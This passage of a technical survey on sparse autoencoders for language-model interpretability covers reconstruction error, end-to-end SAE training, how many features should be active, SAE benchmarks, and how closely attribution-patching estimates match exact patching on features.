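| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

By this fit, even an unlimited dictionary would remove only 40% of the smallest SAE's error. The last row is uncertain for the same reason as the constant term for GPT-4, because it depends on the form of the fitted curve. As dictionary size increased, the nonlinear part stayed roughly flat at the middle layers of both Gemma models but fell somewhat at other layers.

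Using more active features reduced the nonlinear part of the error, but using a better encoder barely changed it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best features, which lowered the total FVU by only 3% to 5%. If an investigator needs the part of the activation that the nonlinear error contains, the most reliable known way to recover more of it is to raise L0, which also increases the number of exact tests.

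Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part does affect the model's predictions. However, it may not consist of ordinary features. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and the first SAE's features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

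The error also varies across tokens. Larger SAEs had the highest error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary helps less with behaviours that depend on those tokens than the average FVU suggests. An investigator can find these tokens with a small SAE before training a large one.

### Training the SAE on the model's output

If minimising FVU favours the wrong directions, one remedy is to train the SAE end to end, based on how its reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The experimenter inserts the SAE's output into the frozen model and trains the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, plus a sparsity penalty. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

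At an L0 of about 40 in the residual stream before layer 6, a standard SAE had a delta loss of 0.23 and an end-to-end SAE had 0.10. To reach a delta loss of about 0.14, the standard SAE needed 69 active features and the end-to-end SAE needed 28. Across L0 values from 50 to 300, end-to-end training reduced delta loss by more than 55%. The standard SAEs still had a higher delta loss even with twice the training data or a dictionary two-thirds larger. They used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, however, so newer activation rules may already achieve part of this gain.

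End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. A more serious drawback for localisation is that the activations at later layers were much further from the original ones than with a standard SAE, although the final predictions were similar. The altered model was apparently computing its answers differently. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different features. An investigator who traces a behaviour through such features could describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

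Braun and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a penalty for reconstruction error at all later layers. The resulting SAE kept most of the reduction in L0, with 37 active features and a delta loss of 0.12. Its later activations were about as accurate as a standard SAE's, and its features were consistent across seeds.

A much shorter procedure gives some of the same benefit. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

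$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

He reset $\alpha$ on every batch to give the two terms equal weight. This fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the delta loss at the same L0. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at $k$ of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At $k = 20$ it did worse and had not fully converged. The time saved can be much larger in big models, because standard training can stop the forward pass at the SAE's layer and reuse the same activations for many SAEs.

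Karvonen also tried small linear corrections after the SAE and low-rank changes to the language model. Each reduced delta loss by itself, but linear corrections added little once he had fine-tuned the SAE. A rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights, about the smallest change possible, gave more than half of the benefit. Standard training therefore seems to leave one simple, easily corrected error, and fine-tuning won't keep halving the loss. If fine-tuning removed half of a delta loss of 0.10 in a model like Chinchilla, the compute equivalent would rise from 10% to about 30%.

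### A better average can hide a worse result on one task

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and the same squared error and still preserve different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions each use one active feature per data point and have a squared error of 0.25, but one distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second. The reconstruction that distorts the second coordinate is better for reading the first, but both have the same FVU.

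Deshpande then trained SAEs to preserve linear readouts, meaning variables that a fitted linear function can predict from the activation. An added loss term compares the predictions of readouts fitted to the true activations with those of readouts fitted to the reconstructions. He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small with about 32 active features, and the SAEs in each pair differed only in whether they used this term. The SAEs trained with it distorted readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less, with almost identical squared error. On ordinary text, they also disturbed the model's predictions slightly less, lowering the KL divergence by 1% to 3%.

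On prompts like the John and Mary one, however, the model was less accurate with the new SAEs than with the standard ones in all three pairs, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. These differences are small and come from one layer of a small model, but they matter because researchers test localisation methods on this kind of task. They show that one SAE can be at least as good as another by FVU, readouts and average KL divergence and still be worse on the behaviour in question, so an investigator has to measure the error's effect on that behaviour directly.

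### Whether better reconstruction predicts better results on other tests

SAEs have uses besides standing in for an activation, and *SAEBench* covers several of them. Its creators trained more than 200 SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The tests include:

- sparse probing, which checks whether one or a few features suffice to detect a known concept;
- RAVEL, which checks whether changing some features can alter one fact about a thing (such as the country Paris is in) and leave related facts alone;
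- feature absorption, which checks for a general feature that stays off on some of its examples because a more specific feature has taken them over.

Absorption directly interferes with localisation. If a feature for words that start with S does not activate on a few such words, patching the feature will understate the concept's effect on prompts that contain the missed words.

SAEs that reconstructed better did not reliably score better. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better. Widening the dictionary improved reconstruction for every design but made absorption worse for nearly all of them. A higher L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL scores and absorption, while a lower one often made features easier for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise,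 close to the range trainers already use on large models.

Some of this disagreement comes from the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them and concluded that two, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, should not be used. Both measure how removing selected features affects a classifier. With 500 features removed, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

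Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs came from these tests. The other three came from absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and from RAVEL and sparse probing, which did better in the audit. So there is still evidence that worse reconstruction can come with better features, but it is weaker than it first appeared.

Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka designs with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is thus the most repeatable measure, which helps explain why researchers keep optimising it. But it can level off before training is complete. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), the error of SAEs on a small arithmetic model stopped falling by epoch 20, while features from different seeds kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000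 epochs.

Fine-tuning is a more direct test because it lowers the delta loss of an existing SAE. Karvonen found that it substantially improved ReLU SAEs on sparse probing and RAVEL. TopK SAEs, which reconstruct better to begin with, changed little and in no consistent direction. Reducing the error may therefore help with other uses mainly when the error is large to begin with.

### When localisation can accept the error

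These results support the common defence that SAEs can be good at finding features, as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were, even when their reconstructions are poor substitutes for the model's activations. An SAE that finds only some of a model's features can still be useful to someone looking for features.

This defence works for localisation when the claim is that a particular feature contributes to a behaviour. The patching method of Cunningham and colleagues leaves the SAE's error in place, so the model never runs on the reconstruction and delta loss does not affect the result. If the patch changes the answer, the effect is real whether the FVU is 0.05 or 0.35. It is still uncertain whether the feature's label is accurate.

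The defence fails when the claim is about completeness, for example that ten features account for a behaviour or that the behaviour does not depend on some concept. A cause that the SAE left out is not among the nodes, and testing every active feature exactly will not find it. The full difference between two prompts at one site consists of the changes in the features plus the change in the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

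$$x^{noise} - x^{clean} = \sum_j \left(f_j^{noise} - f_j^{clean}\right) d_j + \left(e^{noise} - e^{clean}\right)$$

This suggests a criterion for tolerable error that fits the purpose better than FVU or delta loss. The experimenter patches all the features at once, without the error, and divides the effect by that of patching the whole activation. With $g$ as the metric for the behaviour and $\Delta f_j$ as the change in feature $j$, the features' share of the effect is

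$$s = \frac{g\left(x^{clean} + \sum_j \Delta f_j\, d_j\right) - g(x^{clean})}{g(x^{noise}) - g(x^{clean})}$$

Computing $s$ takes two patched runs at each site, however many features are active. If patching the whole activation changes the metric by 2.0 and patching all the features changes it by 1.5, then $s$ is 0.75, and a quarter of the effect involves something the SAE did not capture. Whatever its FVU, an SAE is good enough for a behaviour if $s$ stays close to 1 over many prompt pairs, and not good enough if $s$ is 0.3. A value near 1 on a single pair is weaker evidence, because opposite effects that the SAE missed can cancel out.

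When $s$ is low, replacing AtP with exact patching does not help, because both methods score the same incomplete list of features. The experimenter can allow more active features, which requires more tests, or add the reconstruction error to the list as its own node, which measures how much is missing without identifying it.

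## Theory and synthetic data: how many features should be active

If a language model builds each activation from a definite number of true features, L0 has a correct value, and trainers can't set it just by weighing the work of testing more features against the error of using fewer. An SAE with a different L0 may learn the wrong features, however low its error is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this happens in practice and that most published SAEs have too low an L0.

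### Why too few active features means mixed features

An example with two true features shows the problem. The first feature points along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. On 40% of inputs only the first is present, so the activation is (1, 0). On another 40% both are present, so the activation is (1, 1). On the remaining 20% neither is present. The SAE has two features but may use only one per input.

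If the SAE has learned the true features, it reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly but turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. Its average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Now tilt its first feature so that it points along (0.6, 0.4), which has a squared length of 0.52. The error on each input is the squared length of the activation minus that of its projection onto this direction:

$$(1,0):\; 1 - \frac{0.6^2}{0.52} = 0.308, \qquad (1,1):\; 2 - \frac{(0.6+0.4)^2}{0.52} = 0.077$$

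The average error is now 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, less than half of what the correct SAE achieves.

In this example Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the SAE's second feature at (0, 1), where it is useless because the second true feature never appears alone. If that feature can move too, the SAE can do even better with one feature along (1, 0) and one along (1, 1). Every input then needs at most one active feature, and the error is zero. By the usual measures this SAE is perfect, but neither of its features represents the second true feature on its own.

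This matters when patching is used for localisation. Suppose the clean prompt gives (1, 1), the noise prompt gives (1, 0), and the metric is $g = 3x_1 + x_2$. Only the second concept differs between the prompts, and its effect is −1. In the SAE with zero error, going from the clean prompt to the noise prompt switches the (1, 1) feature off and the (1, 0) feature on. Patching them one at a time gives effects of −4 and +3. Both numbers are exact, but they come mostly from the first concept, which is the same in both prompts. Patching both features together gives the correct total of −1, so the share $s$ of the effect that the features carry is 1 and cannot be used to detect this problem. An SAE sparse enough for exhaustive exact testing may therefore have the wrong nodes to test.

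The result holds for any number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs contain more true features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Tilt feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the average error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

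where $A$ is the event that the SAE uses feature $i$ while feature $j$ is present but left out, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. The rate is negative, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

Their experiments also show this drift. In a toy model with five true features, of which two are active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. When an SAE started from the correct solution and was trained at an L0 of 1.8, four of its features each picked up a component of the fifth. This component was positive when the features tended to appear together, negative when they tended to appear apart, and absent when they were uncorrelated. The formula predicts a positive component in all three cases. The proof leaves out the SAE's bias terms, which may explain the difference.

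A larger toy model has 50 true features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. At an L0 of 5, every SAE feature mixed true features together, yet the squared error was lower than for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 (2.73 compared with 4.88). At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

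This weakens the evidence from training sweeps. When L0 is below the right value, an SAE that mixes features has lower error than the correct SAE at the same sparsity, so a new activation rule that lowers the error-sparsity curve there may only be better at mixing features.

### Looking for the right L0 in a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If two SAE features both contain some of a third true feature, their directions overlap. The proposed measure is the average overlap between all pairs of the $M$ feature directions:

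$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 settled near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. If large models behave the same way, the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty would be some evidence of how many features are active in the model, unlike a value of $k$ chosen in advance.

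Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing scores on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks also peaked near 200. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated that the right L0 is 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, and the *SAEBench* recommendation of 50 to 150 is also below that range.

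This is the best available estimate of the right L0 for a real model because two independent measures agree on it, but it is still rough. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the lowest part of the $c_{dec}$ curve is broad and shallow, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the measure better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding an exact optimum. There may also be no single optimum, because the same L0 could be too low for some features and too high for others. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed purer than at 200, while others were more mixed.

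The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When an SAE had room for only 25 of the toy model's 50 true features, its best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. A larger dictionary for Gemma 2 2B could therefore need an L0 above 250.

### The right L0 does not guarantee the right features

More demanding synthetic tests suggest that setting L0 correctly is necessary but not sufficient. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Many of the features form hierarchies, as "dog" and "golden retriever" would, and some are correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 features because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model they describe.

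No SAE design recovered the true features cleanly at any L0 from 15 to 45. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of an SAE feature's activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's appearances that it detects. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Raising L0 made the SAE features miss fewer appearances but also produced more false positives.

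The benchmark also casts doubt on using better encoders to lower L0. SAEs that used matching pursuit, a slow encoder like the one Mendoza-Smith tested, explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

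*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a worse failure on synthetic data. With 20 true features active on average and a target L0 of 20, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them on one of the two kinds of test data. An SAE can therefore have an FVU of about 0.3, similar to published figures for large models, even when almost all of its features are wrong. Synthetic data can't show that this happens in language models, where many SAE features do match recognisable concepts.

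Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, approach the same problem mathematically. They assume that true features share dimensions in the patterns Elhage and colleagues found in toy models, such as opposite pairs and polygons. For that case they derive an SAE with the lowest possible error, and show that it generally does not return the true features. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions along one axis:

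$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1.0 - 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The SAE reconstructs the input perfectly but returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature has shrunk to a fifth of its size, and the third has vanished. Cui and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one.

This is a much stricter condition than any L0 in use, but it has little relevance to frontier models. In the example, strengths of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 would produce the same activation, so no method could tell which set of strengths was right. A large model has thousands of dimensions and can keep most feature directions nearly perpendicular, which makes such complete cancellation unlikely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite an earlier theorem that features can be recovered, at least locally, if no more than about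 $1/\mu^2$ are active, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two directions. For random directions, this limit grows roughly in proportion to the width of the activation.

Cui and colleagues also propose a remedy that gives more weight in the loss to the parts of the activation that seem to carry fewer overlapping features. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. The gain is modest, and because Pythia's true features are unknown, we can't confirm that the method recovers them better.

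### Features with more than one dimension

All of these models assume that a true feature is a single direction. Some concepts, such as dates and colours, instead seem to occupy a curved region of several dimensions, called a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues ask how an SAE would divide its dictionary between feature manifolds and single-direction features.

When data lie on a circle, for example, an SAE can use a few features as axes and combine them, or place many features around the circle and activate only those near the current point. The second solution is sparser, and in their experiment the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of features lined the circle. The SAE can't use any of those features for a rarer concept.

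To work out the consequences, suppose that true feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and that the SAE spends $n_i$ of its $N$ features on it. Training then amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss that remains for that feature. Michaud and colleagues let frequency fall with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the remaining loss fall as $n^{-\beta}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

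| | Total loss | True features found |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | $\propto N^{-\alpha}$ | $\propto N$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | $\propto N^{-\beta}$ | $\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

In the second case, common manifolds take up most of the features in a larger dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many features recovers only five times as many true ones, and the loss falls by just 11%. A single manifold can have this effect. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features recovered 3 million true ones. Over a limited range of dictionary sizes, such a slow decline in loss would be hard to distinguish from the constant error term in the GPT-4 fit.

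Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real models, but most of their evidence favours the first. The small $\beta$ of about 0.05 comes from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When they also varied the distance from the centre, as happens when a concept varies in strength, the SAE used about two features per dimension and then stopped improving. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 262,000 features, they did not find the large group of nearly parallel directions that a densely covered manifold would produce.

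The estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, feature frequency followed a power law in rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, which also suggests the first case.

The model describes dictionary size and doesn't give a value for L0, but the two are connected. Covering a manifold with many features benefits an SAE only when it is pushed to activate few at once. A low L0 could therefore waste dictionary capacity as well as mix features.

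### The case for a fixed set of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a more optimistic theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list of $M$, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to recover their strengths from the sum. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ for some activations, so under this theory $K$ is a property of the model.

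Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom and never reconstruct perfectly. The central theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. It concerns a dictionary of $m$ features that uses the correct $K$ and has nearly the lowest possible error. Such a dictionary contains a close match for atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. In words, an atom must be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of atoms on the order of $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times larger is sure to recover only 10 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than that.

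The principle leads to three predictions: features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different text should share features, and a large enough SAE should contain both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, of which 32 to 128 were active.

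About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components mostly shared none and never more than 15%. The two largest SAE sizes best recovered every level of three hierarchies (spelling prefixes, places and species).

The spelling test bears most directly on L0. In small SAEs, one feature responded to words starting with "a". In medium-sized SAEs, separate features for "ab", "ap" and so on replaced it, each mixed with some of the general feature. The general feature returned in the largest SAEs. Too low an L0 seems to have caused this splitting, as *Sparse but Wrong* would predict, although researchers have usually blamed larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues had raised the number of active features as the dictionaries grew, and when they gave the smaller SAEs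 as many active features as the largest, the dip at medium sizes disappeared.

Peng and colleagues extend this diagnosis to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found that its features for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a shared San Francisco component mixed into each feature. Because the dictionary was so large, they conclude that the SAE's L0 was too low. This is the only claim in this literature about the right L0 for a frontier model, and the evidence is indirect. Nearby directions could also mean that the model itself represents related places in similar ways. In addition, most features in the largest dictionary were dead, so it had fewer working features than its size suggests.

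Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on residual streams, where localisation takes place. One earlier result there looks unfavourable, because the most important features of Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs on GPT-2 mostly changed with the random seed. If more important features are also more frequent, they should be the most stable under the theory. The result could still fit the theory if 64 active features were too few for GPT-2, which a sweep over $k$ with several seeds would test.

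### What a right L0 would mean for exact testing

Of these results, only the sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B estimate L0 in a language model's residual stream, and both models are small. The table extends the Gemma 2 2B estimate to a model of Chinchilla's shape, whose residual stream is about 3.6 times as wide.

| If the right L0 | L0 at Chinchilla's width | Runs, 1,024 tokens | Reduction compared with neurons |
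|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 200–250 | 16–20 million | 130–160 times |
| Grows with the square root of width | 380–470 | 31–39 million | 70–90 times |
| Grows in proportion to width | 710–890 | 58–73 million | 37–46 times |

At the speed assumed earlier, one chip would need about 70 to 300 days for a single pair of prompts, compared with 34 days at an L0 of 100. That is still feasible for anyone with a few hundred chips. Edges are a bigger problem because their number grows with the square of L0, so there would be 4 to 80 times as many as at an L0 of 100. The last row falls within the 20- to 50-fold reduction that Kramár and colleagues took from a one-layer model in 2024. The values in all three rows may be too low for a frontier dictionary with millions of features, because the estimate comes from a dictionary with 32,768.

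The existing SAEs for larger models can't show which row is right. The highest target L0 in the Gemma 3 suite is 150, below the point where mixing seemed to begin for Gemma 2 2B. To find out, someone would have to train new SAEs with L0 values from about 100 to 1,000 on several models of different widths, and measure where $c_{dec}$ and the probing scores reverse direction.

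## Experiments comparing gradient estimates with exact patching on features

If gradient estimates closely match the results of exact patching, researchers can skip most of the exact tests. Attribution patching (AtP), which makes such estimates, ranks neurons and attention heads well, but the evidence for SAE features is newer and more mixed. In small models, AtP estimates a feature's effect on the output very accurately but often fails to predict its effect on other features.

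### Features and errors in one graph

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, with SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. They rewrite each activation as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error, and treat every feature and every error as a node. The right-hand side equals $x$ exactly, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original.

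Marks and colleagues hold the error $e$ constant when they compute feature gradients, because if the software calculates $e$ as $x - \hat{x}$ and then adds it to $\hat{x}$, any change in a feature cancels out and its gradient is zero. They pass the gradient at $x$ directly back to earlier layers. The estimate for an error node is the change in $e$ times the gradient at $x$. At any one site, the estimates for the features and the error add up to the AtP estimate for the whole activation, so AtP also gives a rough idea of how much of an effect the SAE missed.

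They tried this on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are", for example. A circuit is a subset $C$ of the nodes. To score it, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance $m$ survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 features and error nodes explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 nodes to explain half with neurons. The gap may partly reflect the attribution method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neuron circuits without error nodes match SAE circuits when attribution uses relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with other propagation rules. Small feature circuits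 can also leave much of the performance unexplained. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Much of the behaviour depends on the error nodes, even though the SAEs used by Marks and colleagues missed only 1% to 15% of the variance at most sites. When they removed the residual stream errors from their circuits, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. Ablating a few features eliminated performance even with every error left in place, so the errors could not produce the behaviour alone. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out that error nodes also have no labels and are not sparse.

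An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. Their method found 67 features behind its decisions, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy from 62% to 88% on a balanced set of biographies. This measurement is an exact test of the whole group, so it does not depend on the accuracy of any single estimate.

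Across all these SAEs, about 1,860 features are active on an average token. A six-token sentence therefore has about 11,000 active features, few enough to test one by one in such a small model. Gradient estimates were more useful for a larger project in the same paper, finding circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours.

### A feature's effect on the output

Marks and colleagues checked their estimates by exactly patching features and errors on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Their scatter plots show that AtP agreed well with exact patching at most sites but underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate at those sites, so the team used that method in its main experiments.

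Zhang and Wang provide a formula for the error. Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to an activation $a$, and let $M$ now be the metric. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{AtP}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \Phi$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. If $H$ changes smoothly along the patch, the remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to $\|\delta\|^3$.

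The formula suggests why gradient estimates should be more accurate for features than for larger nodes. Suppose that moving a whole activation by a fraction $t$ of its change alters the metric by $10t - 4t^2$. The full change has a true effect of 6 and an AtP estimate of 10, or 67% too high. If ten features each supply a tenth of the change, patching one of them has a true effect of 0.96 and an estimate of 1, or only 4% too high. Making a node's change ten times smaller makes the first-order term ten times smaller and the curvature term a hundred times smaller. Gradient estimates may therefore be more accurate for SAEs with a higher L0 if each feature contributes less, although these SAEs need a larger number of exact tests.

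Measurements on GPT-2 Small are consistent with this. Zhang and Wang found a median AtP error of 42% for the whole residual stream at a position. They then split the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 into SAE features and compared AtP with exact patching on 50 prompts like the John and Mary one. Each layer had about 2,500 features with a measurable effect. The correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The average error was already very small, and adding the curvature term cut it by 81% and 86%, respectively.

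This is the best numerical evidence that AtP works for features, but it covers one task in a model with 124 million parameters. It also leaves out the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found the largest errors. Estimates can be wrong despite a high correlation, because a few features with large effects can dominate the correlation, and estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly.

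Accurate single-feature effects also don't determine the effect of a group. In the example above, the exact effects of the ten features add up to 9.6, but changing all ten together has an effect of 6. Exact patching of one feature at a time therefore has the same limitation as AtP. Measuring a group's effect requires patching the whole group in one run.

### Correcting estimates for curvature

The curvature term matters more for larger nodes. Zhang and Wang compute it with a Hessian-vector product, which gives $H\delta$ without building the full Hessian. The software computes the gradient in one backward pass, multiplies it by $\delta$, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass. This took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for AtP.

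When $\delta$ is large, a single correction can overshoot, so they also divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model | Task | AtP | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
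| Gemma 2 2B | Facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction worked well on the name task in Llama 3.1 8B, so it can help in models much larger than GPT-2. It helped little on factual recall. Curvature may not be the main problem there, because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but their error was still 41% with ten steps in Gemma 2 2B. The two methods also gave nearly the same estimates on factual recall in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while both differed a lot from exact patching. Either the metric changes too abruptly for both methods, or the exact patch and the gradient did not measure quite the same intervention.

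Errors of this size can change which components an investigator finds. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, one head had the seventh-largest true effect out of 144, but AtP underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Someone who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang flag such cases with a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the AtP estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%, but it also flagged many accurate estimates. They also found that the curvature of a node's own activation function is a bad substitute for the curvature of the whole network. The two were almost uncorrelated, and correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

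The correction has a limited role for SAE features. As with neurons, exact patching takes less compute than correcting one feature at a time. Computing the product for all features at once is much cheaper, but entry by entry it gives

$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term belongs to feature $i$ alone. The other terms describe its interactions with the other features, which exact patching of a single feature does not include.

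### Why edges are harder

The feature results look very different from the edge results of Syed and colleagues, which had an $R^2$ of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52. They tested a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation. For the edges with the worst errors, they gradually moved the activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. The metric's curve flattened out, like $10t - 4t^2$, so its initial slope overestimated the total change.

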